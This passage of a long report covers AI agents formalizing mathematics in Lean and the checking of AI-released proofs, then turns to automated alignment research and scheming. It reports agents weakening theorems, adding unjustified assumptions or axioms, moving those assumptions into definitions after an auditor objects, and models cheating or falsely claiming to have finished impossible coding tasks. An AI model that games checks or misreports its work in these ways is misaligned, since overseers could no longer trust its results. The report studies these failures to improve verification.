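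Three AI judges also score each target from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for proof integrity and one for code quality. A target needs at least 3 from each. To prevent leniency, the faithfulness judge is instructed not to give a passing score if its own comments call a discrepancy "significant" or "meaningful". In a test on a book with 39 targets, the full system completed 77% within a fixed budget, compared with 51% for a version without the evaluation after each merge. The test covered only one small book, but the result suggests that checking finished work can speed up a project by showing agents what to fix.

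In the 71% figure, Rammal and colleagues count a theorem as formalized even if its proof uses another target that still has a gap. This helps them locate faults, because otherwise one gap would count against every theorem that depends on it. But some of the 2,855 results may therefore rest on unchecked lemmas.

Mathematicians who know Lean independently reviewed the formalization of the 39-target book. They judged most of it solid but found that the last two results, among the hardest, relied on axioms that the agents had added. This fits the system's own evaluation, which had passed 37 of the 39 targets. The reviewers also listed less serious problems, including a lemma that assumed a formula it should have proved.

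One departure from the book corrected a mistake. The book omits a condition from a theorem of Kronecker. Without that condition, the theorem would apply to (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1, and would imply that some power of it equals 1, which is false. The Lean version includes the condition. An audit that counted every difference from the source as an error would have marked this correction as one.

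### A theorem proved for n up to 7

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents' formal statements match the originals. They had agents formalize a textbook by John Butcher on the numerical solution of differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. The agents produced complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements and partial proofs for another 12. An AI judge then compared 95 of the Lean statements with the book and found that 40 (42%) did not imply what the book says.

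One theorem in the book concerns a special kind of n × n matrix and holds for every n. The agents proved seven separate theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. All seven are true, but they don't cover larger matrices. In other cases the agents formalized only one part of a definition that had several, or added an assumption that the book does not make.

Meek and colleagues also audited the code from Grinberg's book. The judge examined 1,438 statements, many more than the 340 targets, and found 253 (18%) unfaithful. The code was missing only five proofs, all for exercises the agents had left open on purpose, so counting missing proofs would not have revealed any of the unfaithful statements.

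Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts on their own project. They agreed with all ten "faithful" verdicts and eight of the ten "unfaithful" ones. In both disagreements, the judge had misunderstood a Mathlib convention. For example, in the book, a matrix is stable if some constant limits the size of all its powers. The Lean version takes that constant as an input, a standard way to write such a definition, but the judge treated it as an extra assumption. If two in ten "unfaithful" verdicts are wrong across the whole project, the 42% falls to about 34%, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only ten verdicts.

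Meek and colleagues also had a second model compare each original statement with a prose translation of the Lean code. The two methods flagged almost the same share of statements overall, but they often flagged different ones. For Grinberg's book, they agreed on 78.4% of the statements and disagreed on 21.6%. The shares they flagged add up to 36.8%, which counts statements flagged by both twice, so both methods flagged about (36.8 − 21.6)/2, or 7.6%, of the statements.

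| Formalized book | Flagged by direct comparison | Flagged after translation into prose | Flagged by both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis | 42% | 40% | 27% |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 18% | 19% | 8% |

If most of the objections raised by only one method are mistaken, the true share for Grinberg's book could well be below 18%. If each method misses many errors, it could be higher. The agreement between the methods, which Meek and colleagues take as a sign that the rates are real, is better evidence that unfaithful statements are common than that either method can identify them.

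They suggest that agents did worse on numerical analysis because there was less existing theory to build on. Differences in reviewing may also have contributed. In Grinberg's project, a reviewer compared each change with the book, whereas the evaluator in the numerical analysis project mainly scored progress.

An unfaithful statement is usually still true. Lean rejects any later proof that applies the matrix theorem to n = 8, so the weak version can't make anything else in the code false. It does harm outside Lean, when someone reads in a summary that agents have formalized the theorem and assumes this means the textbook version. The theorem's name can mislead readers in the same way, because it doesn't mention the limit of 7.

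### Assumptions added along the way

An agent that can't prove some step may add it to the theorem as an assumption. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. Their agents formalized five major theorems about how statistical estimates behave in very large samples, and one agent, the auditor, had to look for such added assumptions.

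One of the five theorems limits how accurate any estimator can be. It covers any "bowl-shaped" penalty for errors, which for a single number means that the penalty is symmetric and never falls as the error grows. The agents got stuck and added four assumptions, including one that the penalty must grow without limit. This rules out, for instance, a penalty of 0 for errors up to 1 and 1 for all larger errors, which the original theorem covers. The code still compiled, and Lean's list of axioms was still clean.

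The auditor keeps a table with a row for every assumption in a main theorem. Each row must quote the passage of the book that states or implies the assumption, or explain the technical reason Lean needs it. The instructions forbid "implicit in book" as the only justification. None of the four added assumptions passed, so the agents had to find another proof.

In another of the five theorems, the agents introduced three unsupported assumptions. After the auditor objected, they moved two of them into the definitions of the objects in the theorem, and the theorem itself again appeared free of unsupported assumptions. But the auditor also checks definitions, and it found the two assumptions there. The agents then replaced the whole argument with one based on an example in the book.

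Wei and colleagues describe seven unsupported assumptions in drafts of two theorems and report none in the final versions of the five theorems. The final count comes from their own audit, and they do not give an error rate for the whole project. The case is most useful for showing that the agents added these assumptions when a proof was going badly. A statement that starts out faithful may therefore become unfaithful as the work continues.

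### A true theorem with poor parts

If people write the main statement themselves, agents have far less room to change its meaning. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, did this for Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. Their statement used only definitions that were already in Mathlib, so an agent could not make the theorem easy by redefining its terms. The agents worked from a textbook proof and completed a formal proof of roughly 5,000 lines in nine days.

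One of the two authors, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, then reviewed the code as a possible contribution to a shared library. The agents had made 62 definitions of their own, and he judged 61 of them poor. Most were too narrow or had no real purpose. Some of the intermediate theorems were also too weak. In several places an agent set out to prove x = y, found that the rest of the proof needed only "if x = 0, then y = 0", and proved that instead.

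The main theorem is correct, but these design faults matter to anyone who wants to build on the code. In two weeks of revisions after the review, the agents made every specific change to the theorems that the reviewer had asked for, but they rarely spotted similar problems themselves, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. An agent can check whether it has renamed a file or removed an assumption, but it has no such test for whether a definition will suit a future project.

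### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, AI agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The work reportedly took eleven days and came to about fourteen million lines of Lean. Reading all the code at five seconds a line would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

This matters little for the theorem itself. Its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader who knows some Lean can confirm in minutes that it is Fermat's Last Theorem. If the kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, the theorem is true, barring a bug in the kernel. Badly chosen definitions in the middle of the code could make the proof longer or harder to find, but could not make its conclusion false.

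Much less follows about the intermediate results. The known proofs use deep results on elliptic curves and modular forms, which are important in their own right. A lemma in the code may have the name of one of these results but prove only the special case that the next step required. The agents in Ilin and Nugent's project often proved only the special case they needed. Anyone who wants to use such a lemma elsewhere has to check its statement and every definition behind it. As with Flyspeck, the formal proof also doesn't show that the published papers it draws on are correct.

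A formalized textbook is in this respect harder to trust than a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has no single final statement that makes the rest unimportant. Grinberg's book had 340 targets, and each must be compared separately with the original.

### Translating Lean back into prose

A model can make that comparison easier by translating the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original. A second model, or a person, then compares the translation with the original. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Theo, a system that formalizes research papers. Theo first removes all comments from the code, because an agent's comments may describe what it meant to write. It then makes two comparisons using a translation and two using the code directly, with two different models for each pair. Theo rejects a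 statement if it has even one confirmed error.

A translation should easily expose a theorem that stops at n = 7 or has an extra assumption, but it is less likely to expose a wrong definition. A theorem about the Bender–Knuth involution can look right in prose even if the Lean code defines a different map, and nobody will notice the mistake without examining the definition itself. Theo therefore has agents prove some well-known facts about each new definition before they use it. If they can't, the definition may be wrong or awkward. The volunteers in the Liquid Tensor Experiment tested their definitions with examples for a similar reason.

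The low overlap in Meek and colleagues' audit is a reason to use both kinds of comparison. When only one flags a statement, a person should check it. For Grinberg's book, that would have meant checking about 310 of the 1,438 statements (about 22%).

### Making imported results visible

Research papers rely on earlier papers, and formalizing those too can take far more work than formalizing the paper itself. Theo instead lets an agent declare a cited result as an axiom, labelled with its source. Rammal and colleagues treated hidden axioms as cheating, but a declared axiom can be useful because Lean's list of axioms then shows the reader which cited results remain unchecked.

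Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the main theorems of seven papers, with at most three such axioms in each and none in two of them. One of the seven was OpenAI's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Theo's formalization relies on two earlier results. Another system's formalization, more than twice as long, relies on the same two, which makes it less likely that either left out a dependency.

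An axiom can be false because an agent left out a condition when copying a theorem, or because the theorem itself was wrong as published, as Roos's theorem on lim¹ was. Theo has AI judges compare each axiom with the cited result. For the Erdős paper, the researchers checked both the axioms and the cited results by hand. A person can realistically do this every time if each paper has only two or three axioms.

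The same policy exposed an error in a published combinatorics paper by Pham. Theo's agents could not prove one of its bounds, and they found a counterexample, confirmed by an expert, to a lemma in the printed argument. The theorem may still be true. The agents declared the unproved bound as an axiom and proved everything else, so the formal version shows exactly where the gap is. If they had instead added the bound to the theorem as an assumption, the code would still have compiled, but the list of axioms would not have shown the gap.

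### Reviewing a statement again when it changes

A review covers only the version of a statement that was reviewed. *LeanMarathon* describes a system for long formalization projects, where statements drift and local repairs can damage distant parts of the code. Changing a definition is especially dangerous because it can alter the meaning of many theorems that use it, even though their text stays the same.

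The simplest protection is to lock the statement. Theo accepts a proof only if the statement it proves matches the one the agent received, character for character. But agents sometimes have good reason to change a statement, as with Kronecker's theorem, so a project also needs a way to reopen the review. The system in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) requires a final review whenever an agent reports that a theorem is finished. This review compares the Lean statement with the textbook, the original plan and the history of the work.

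Wei and colleagues made part of this automatic. Their software saves full copies of the five main statements and of the project-specific definitions they depend on. It reports any change to these and won't save the new version until an agent has also updated the table of justifications. This check can't catch a statement that was wrong from the start. An AI auditor also decides whether a change is acceptable, but in this project it ran on the same model as the agents that made the changes, so it may miss the same errors they do.

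The saved copy is also short enough for people to read, at under 1,000 lines compared with about 80,700 for the whole library. Checking a textbook is a larger task but still manageable. At an assumed ten minutes each, a specialist could compare the 340 targets in Grinberg's book with the original in about 57 hours, plus some time for the definitions they use. That is a modest addition to a project that cost $100,000. But Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that formalizing the foundations of modern research would take 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At the same rate, checking just the main statements would take roughly 30 to 300 working years.

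## Proofs released in bulk in 2026, and the experts who check them

When agents formalize a textbook, people already have good reason to think its theorems are true. In 2026, AI companies also released hundreds of proofs of open problems, which readers could not compare with a book.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports unusually clear figures on how many such proofs survive inspection. Google DeepMind researchers gave an AI system 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Erdős's questions. An AI verifier checked the proofs, which were written in ordinary language, and removed most of the answers. Mathematicians graded the rest.

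| Stage | Answers left | What removed the others |
|---|---|---|
| The system attempted a problem | 700 | |
| The AI verifier accepted the answer | about 200 | The system found nothing, or the verifier saw a mistake |
| Mathematicians found the argument valid | 63 | The argument was wrong |
| The argument answered the intended question | 13 | The answer fitted the wording of the problem but missed its point |

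More than two-thirds of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. If the system answered every problem, it gave 637 wrong answers, and the verifier accepted about 137 of them, or roughly one in five. If the system left some problems unanswered, it gave fewer wrong answers, and the verifier accepted a larger share of them.

In the final stage, the researchers removed 50 arguments that were valid but did not answer the problem Erdős intended. He often stated a problem in a sentence or two, and the wording may lack a condition that any specialist would supply, as in the conjecture that Alexeev tried to formalize. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mismatch, because the literal wording, once formalized, would have had a valid proof, so a person had to notice it. The researchers also found that earlier papers had already solved 8 of the remaining 13 problems, which left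 five solutions that appeared to be new.

### What OpenAI released in October

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted a far larger collection, produced by an internal model it had not released. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the collection had 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to "all 372 of these papers" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), but 372 is the number of problems.

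TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a result in the release. Some of those results are only partial solutions.

With so many failed attempts, OpenAI needed a much stricter filter than DeepMind's verifier. Had it accepted one wrong answer in five, the release would have contained over 700 false results, almost twice as many as the results it actually contained. For 95% of the 372 to be right, OpenAI's checks could have accepted no more than about one wrong answer in 190. (This again assumes that every failed attempt produced an answer. The checks could have been laxer if the model often gave up.)

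Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI's notes accompanying the collection warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. Chen also reports the company's estimate that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service at the time. At that rate, all 372 results would have taken about 1,100 hours, or 46 days for a single user producing them one after another. The estimate probably leaves out problems that yielded no result.

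### One sign error and three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7. As Retraction Watch explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A wrong sign can invalidate a proof because the sign may determine whether two terms cancel or add.

One of the three is about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes, a case of the Hodge conjecture, which is among the best-known open problems in geometry. Its folder name includes the date September 18, 2026. If the model finished the manuscript then, any checks OpenAI made over the next 18 days missed the flaw, which was found within a day of publication.

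The two papers relied on the faulty construction as an unchecked lemma. Nobody had a list of the results that relied on Roos's theorem. In this case, though, a single company had all three manuscripts and knew that two of them depended on the same construction, so it could withdraw them together. Warning anyone elsewhere who had begun to use them would have been harder.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). It also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and updating a citation. By then it had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, a little over 2%. A spokesperson said the company would correct errors where possible and withdraw any papers it couldn't fix.

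On November 12 Kevin Buzzard still counted only three retractions. That is mildly encouraging, but it could also mean that few people had read the other papers closely.

A random spot check would probably have missed the sign error. Someone who picked 50 of the 722 papers at random would have had about a 19% chance of including at least one of the three affected papers, and would then have had to notice the mistake. It makes more sense to start with arguments that other papers use, because checking the shared construction in one paper would have protected all three.

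### What to ask when a proof "is checked in Lean"

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard disagrees both with readers who assume that a paper with Lean code must be correct and with those who dismiss the code on the grounds that Lean has had a serious bug and that AI systems cheat. He sets out what a reader should ask instead.

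He begins with whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. As a warning, he gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it would reject any proof of it. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the problem at once.

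In the same comparison, Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how complicated a singular point is. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself.

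The file that states the corollary is in a folder for comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a statement fixed in advance. Comparator can confirm that the proof establishes the corollary, but it has no access to the paper, so it can't detect that the paper claims more. A summary saying that OpenAI's proof of Lech's conjecture "comes with Lean code" would be true but misleading.

Some statements are much harder to compare. Lean's library Mathlib doesn't yet contain all the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, and a proposed formal statement of it relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. Axiom's agents proved a statement of the classification of finite simple groups that relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, scattered through a library of AI-written code. Buzzard has not met anyone who says they have carefully checked that library's definitions of the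 sporadic groups.

He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code had defined the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. This reasoning is weaker for a definition that is too broad. If one family on the list included groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove than the real classification, and a proof would not be evidence that the statement is right.

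Next, somebody other than the producer has to compile the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he puts at 13 million lines. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since an unknown program might delete his files, but the computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything he hadn't seen compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

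A mathematician who wanted to check a company's proof needed the company's hardware. There is no sign that this affected the result, and anyone with a similar machine can repeat the check. But few university mathematicians have one, so fewer people can check the largest proofs independently.

By mid-November nobody had systematically run such tests on OpenAI's collection, although the code was public. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

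### The kernel bug and the logic behind Lean

The bug that sceptics mention was a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, the kind that can make a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. Buzzard refers his readers to a postmortem that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published on August 1, 2026. The bug matters more now than it would have ten years ago. A person who writes a proof by hand is unlikely to run into a kernel bug, but an agent that makes millions of attempts and gets a reward for each accepted proof might find one and exploit it.

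Recovering from a kernel bug is fairly easy. Once developers fix the kernel, a computer can recheck old proofs without anyone rereading them. But if a journal discovers that one of its referees was careless, somebody has to review all of that referee's papers again.

Comparator can guard against undiscovered bugs by using a second kernel, nanoda. According to Lean's instructions for the tool, nanoda is optional, and the sample configuration has it switched off. A proof reported as passing comparator may therefore have passed only one kernel.

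Even a proof checker with no bugs could accept a proof of a false statement if its logic were contradictory. Thomas Hales discusses this risk in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type and certain paradoxical expressions are ungrammatical. One is "the set of all sets that do not contain themselves", which Bertrand Russell used in 1901 to show that the set theory of his day was contradictory.

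Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner on how to translate between standard set theory and the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Set theory can be expressed in that type theory, and a version of the type theory can be expressed in set theory with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably be a disaster for ordinary mathematics too, and readers have less reason to spend time on this risk than on anything else that could go wrong with a Lean proof.

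Hales also reports that agents took 11 days to write Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is 26 times as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture and about five times as long as Mathlib, to which more than 700 people have contributed since 2017. Mathlib's contributors have examined its definitions carefully, so Buzzard trusts a statement that uses only Mathlib. Nobody can examine 13 million new lines as carefully in the time it takes agents to write them.

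### The Yang–Mills committee

On October 26 OpenAI announced another group of results, and this time it asked outside experts to examine the proofs before anyone else saw them. One result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the forces between particles. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the theory in 1954. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (字母榜, 2026) quotes Yang, aged 96, recalling that he and Mills had hesitated to publish because the theory seemed to require a charged particle with no mass, which nobody had seen. He added that field theory still had no exact mathematical description.

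Physicists have calculated with the quantum version of the theory for decades without a proof that it exists. Such a proof has to construct a mathematical object that meets all the requirements of a quantum theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) and show that this object is Yang–Mills theory. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, about the masses of the theory's particles, remained open.

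OpenAI set up a team of experts for each of three sets of results. According to 字母榜, each team's duties are to understand the proof, verify it, explain it to others, check whether it credited earlier work and decide how to release it. David Gross, a physicist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), chaired the Yang–Mills team, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* says that the team's remit also covers the theory of the strong nuclear force and possible completions of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles.

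In their second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 3, 2026), the five committee members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, write that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones, and the formal proof with the informal one. They hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. On November 5, Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported that the other 1,147 pages would have to wait. According to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026), the release was announced on November 9 and took place on November 10, with one part still missing.

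In their fourth statement, of November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found that the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

Suppose, for example, that someone claims to have constructed the square root of 2 and proves, as evidence, that there is a positive number whose square lies between 1 and 3. The theorem is true and the proof may be flawless, but 1.5 also satisfies it, since its square is 2.25. Anyone who knows only the theorem can't tell which number the person has constructed. They would need a stronger test, such as whether the number's square is exactly 2.

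Existence theorems in physics can have the same weakness. A theory in which particles never interact meets many of the general requirements of a quantum theory, such as sensible probabilities and agreement with relativity. A theorem that listed only those requirements would therefore establish nothing specific to Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues did not say in the November 25 statement which property OpenAI's theorem had left unspecified.

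They wrote stronger tests of their own, and the submission passed with no repair to OpenAI's construction. In the example, this would mean that the number really was the square root of 2 and only the theorem about it was too vague. But if the committee had only compiled the code, it would have accepted the weaker theorem as proof of the announced one and been right only by luck.

Lean's manual recommends that a trusted person write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Here the company that produced the proof also chose the statement, and the experts had to replace it afterwards. For famous problems, people can write the statements in advance. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of such statements, and the long statement of the Hodge conjecture was proposed for it. Someone still has to check each statement, but they can do so before a proof is released and people are waiting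 for a verdict.

The committee also complained that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. Credit is partly a matter of fairness, but it also helps with checking, because a citation shows what the proof depends on. A reader who knows that an argument adapts an older one can look up where the older one had trouble and ask the people who worked on it. DeepMind's researchers had a similar worry about their Erdős solutions, since a model may reproduce an argument it learned from the literature as if it were new.

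### Whether to hold a proof back

Many mathematicians objected to the wait. The most prominent objection came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. According to its website, the group formed after OpenAI approached some members about an advisory board and they decided to create an independent body instead.

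On October 27, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a passage on Mastodon in which the group said that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was delaying the release until the Lean proof was complete. Since the company now said it was complete, the group saw "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem. In this dispute, Jaffe sat on the committee that was holding the proof, and Witten was a member of the advisory group that wanted it released.

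Douglas and colleagues defended the delay on November 25. They had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's claim, and thought they should treat it like anyone else's. The experience convinced them that checking a proof before release is valuable, because the public then receives it with an account of what it does and does not establish. They pointed out that the preprint server most physicists use also holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them.

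The committee was right that a complete Lean proof did not settle the matter, since the code compiled even though the theorem was too weak. That is a better reason to check the proof than to check it in private. If the Lean files had been public on October 27, other specialists could have examined the theorem at the same time, and some might have found the weakness sooner. Private access also gave five people a head start on ideas that their colleagues wanted to use. However, an early public verdict that the theorem was too weak could easily have been reported as a failure of the proof.

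The committee eventually conceded on the policy but defended what it had done. It said that the group applying such a rule should not also set it, and proposed that a professional society organise a discussion. Until that discussion took place, it would not delay any releases, so it published everything it still had, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of.

Labels of this kind, like the question marks in Polymath8's log, address most of both sides' concerns as long as they stay attached to the results. The main risk is that someone citing a result in a later paper will leave out the word "unassessed".

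The Lean proof was public 15 days after OpenAI's announcement, and the committee's account of its review followed 15 days later. This is very fast compared with the review of the Kepler conjecture proof, where 12 referees gave up after about four years. But five leading physicists still spent much of a month on one result, even though a computer had already checked every logical step of the proof.

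### Who reads 722 papers

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton, two of the harshest critics of the October release, apply this argument to OpenAI's papers in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that the process depends on human attention, which is limited. If companies flood the literature with papers that nobody has examined, which the two call industrial pollution, readers will lose the ability to tell which papers matter.

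The comparison with pollution is apt in one respect. OpenAI decided how many papers to publish, and mathematicians it doesn't employ, who had no say in that decision, have to work out which are right. But DeMillo and Lipton's account makes the older process sound better than it was for large proofs. Readers never fully checked the classification of finite simple groups or the Kepler proof, and in both cases a proof assistant completed the check.

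Human readers still have to decide what a theorem means and whether it was worth proving. They removed the 50 Erdős solutions that didn't address the intended problems and found the weakness in the Yang–Mills theorem, neither of which a proof-checking kernel could have done.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release itself. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that the advisory group had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. According to 金融界, the association also called publishing more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

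Aaronson thinks the complaint is absurd, and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who wanted all his strange new identities. He expects people to do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers, but only once mathematicians understand them, and he wants human understanding to remain central. So although he welcomes the results, he also sees readers as the limiting factor.

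The complaint also has a practical side that Aaronson's joke doesn't address. In Polymath8, mistakes were found within days when another group needed the number. Errors go unnoticed when nobody is waiting for the result. Many of OpenAI's problems were famous enough to have eager readers, but those readers couldn't take up all 372 answers released on one day at once.

About 400 of the 722 papers have no Lean code. If a specialist needs a week to check each one, which is an assumption and an optimistic one for hard papers, checking them all would take about eight working years. Producing each result took about three hours of computing. The checking is also hard to share out, because an expert on Lech's conjecture can't replace an expert on quantum fields. The Yang–Mills committee has already had trouble keeping up. It offered to look at other people's work on the theory, received several submissions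 and then said it couldn't promise to review every one, although it plans to recruit more experts.

Even measuring what AI can do takes experts' time. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague built from unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. Contributors had to either give up a result they might have published or do a small research project just for the test. In September Raju reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

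There are already far too many formal statements for people to check. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* mentions that one system, Goedel-Prover, translated 1.64 million statements into Lean. At a minute each, one person would need almost 14 working years to compare them with the originals. Some bad translations are tolerable in this case because the statements were training material, but a collection that mathematicians are meant to build on needs a higher standard.

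Lean code can greatly reduce the work of checking a proof when the statement is simple. About 250 of OpenAI's theorems have code that contains the main result. If comparing each statement with its paper takes half an hour, one person who knows Lean and the subject could finish in a little over three weeks, and computers could do the rest of the checking. The estimate doesn't hold for results whose definitions run to thousands of lines, such as the classification, or whose meaning is itself a research question, as with Yang–Mills theory.

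## Automated alignment research, where few results can be checked

Mathematicians who receive hundreds of AI-written proofs can check many of them with the proof assistant Lean. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has no such check for its most important conclusions. AI companies still want agents to do more of this research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* justifies this by arguing that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

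*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to cause harm. In the plan the paper examines, a company first confirms that its current agents are not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then work with human researchers to find out whether the next, more capable generation is safe to deploy. If it is, the new agents help assess the generation after that, and people hand over more of the work each time.

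Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research into a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe. For Bowkis and colleagues, this is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The plan could fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. In the second case, the company would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and ask how a company could fail while believing it had succeeded.

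### Tasks without an answer key

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, whereas a fuzzy task has none, though people can still be good at judging the result. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, but nobody can define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones whose results people systematically misjudge. Physicists in the 19th century, for example, widely accepted without good evidence that light travels through a medium called the ether.

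Alignment researchers can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. They measure substitutes instead, such as its answers in honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave. Alignment research therefore depends on judging how much these results reveal about the real system. If people tend to read too much into honesty tests, agents trained on their judgements will learn to do the same, and reviewers with the same tendency will agree with the agents' conclusions.

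Even work that looks well defined involves such decisions. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a scenario and interpret the transcript. In the invented monitor example, the whole conclusion depended on one worker's opinion about which 50 transcripts showed cheating.

Agents also misreport their results on tasks with clear success criteria. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, but for most open research questions they don't know whether an answer is possible.

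### Combining studies that are each sound

An overall safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it states its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose five studies test a new agent for scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing it if it is there. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they can miss it only because of one assumption they all share, the chance that all five miss it is 20%.

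The table is also based on the assumptions that researchers put the chance of scheming at 10% before the studies and that a non-scheming agent always passes.

| How the studies can mislead | Chance that all five miss a scheming agent | Chance of scheming after all five find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Through a shared flaw 5% of the time, otherwise independently | 5% | 1 in 180 |
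| Only through a shared flaw | 20% | 1 in 46 |

In every row, each study has a 20% chance of misleading. A 5% chance of a shared flaw makes it more than 150 times as likely that all five studies mislead as it would be if they were independent. In the last row, the five studies together provide no more evidence than one. A reviewer could check all five papers and find nothing wrong, because whoever combines the results makes the mistake by multiplying the probabilities as if the studies were independent.

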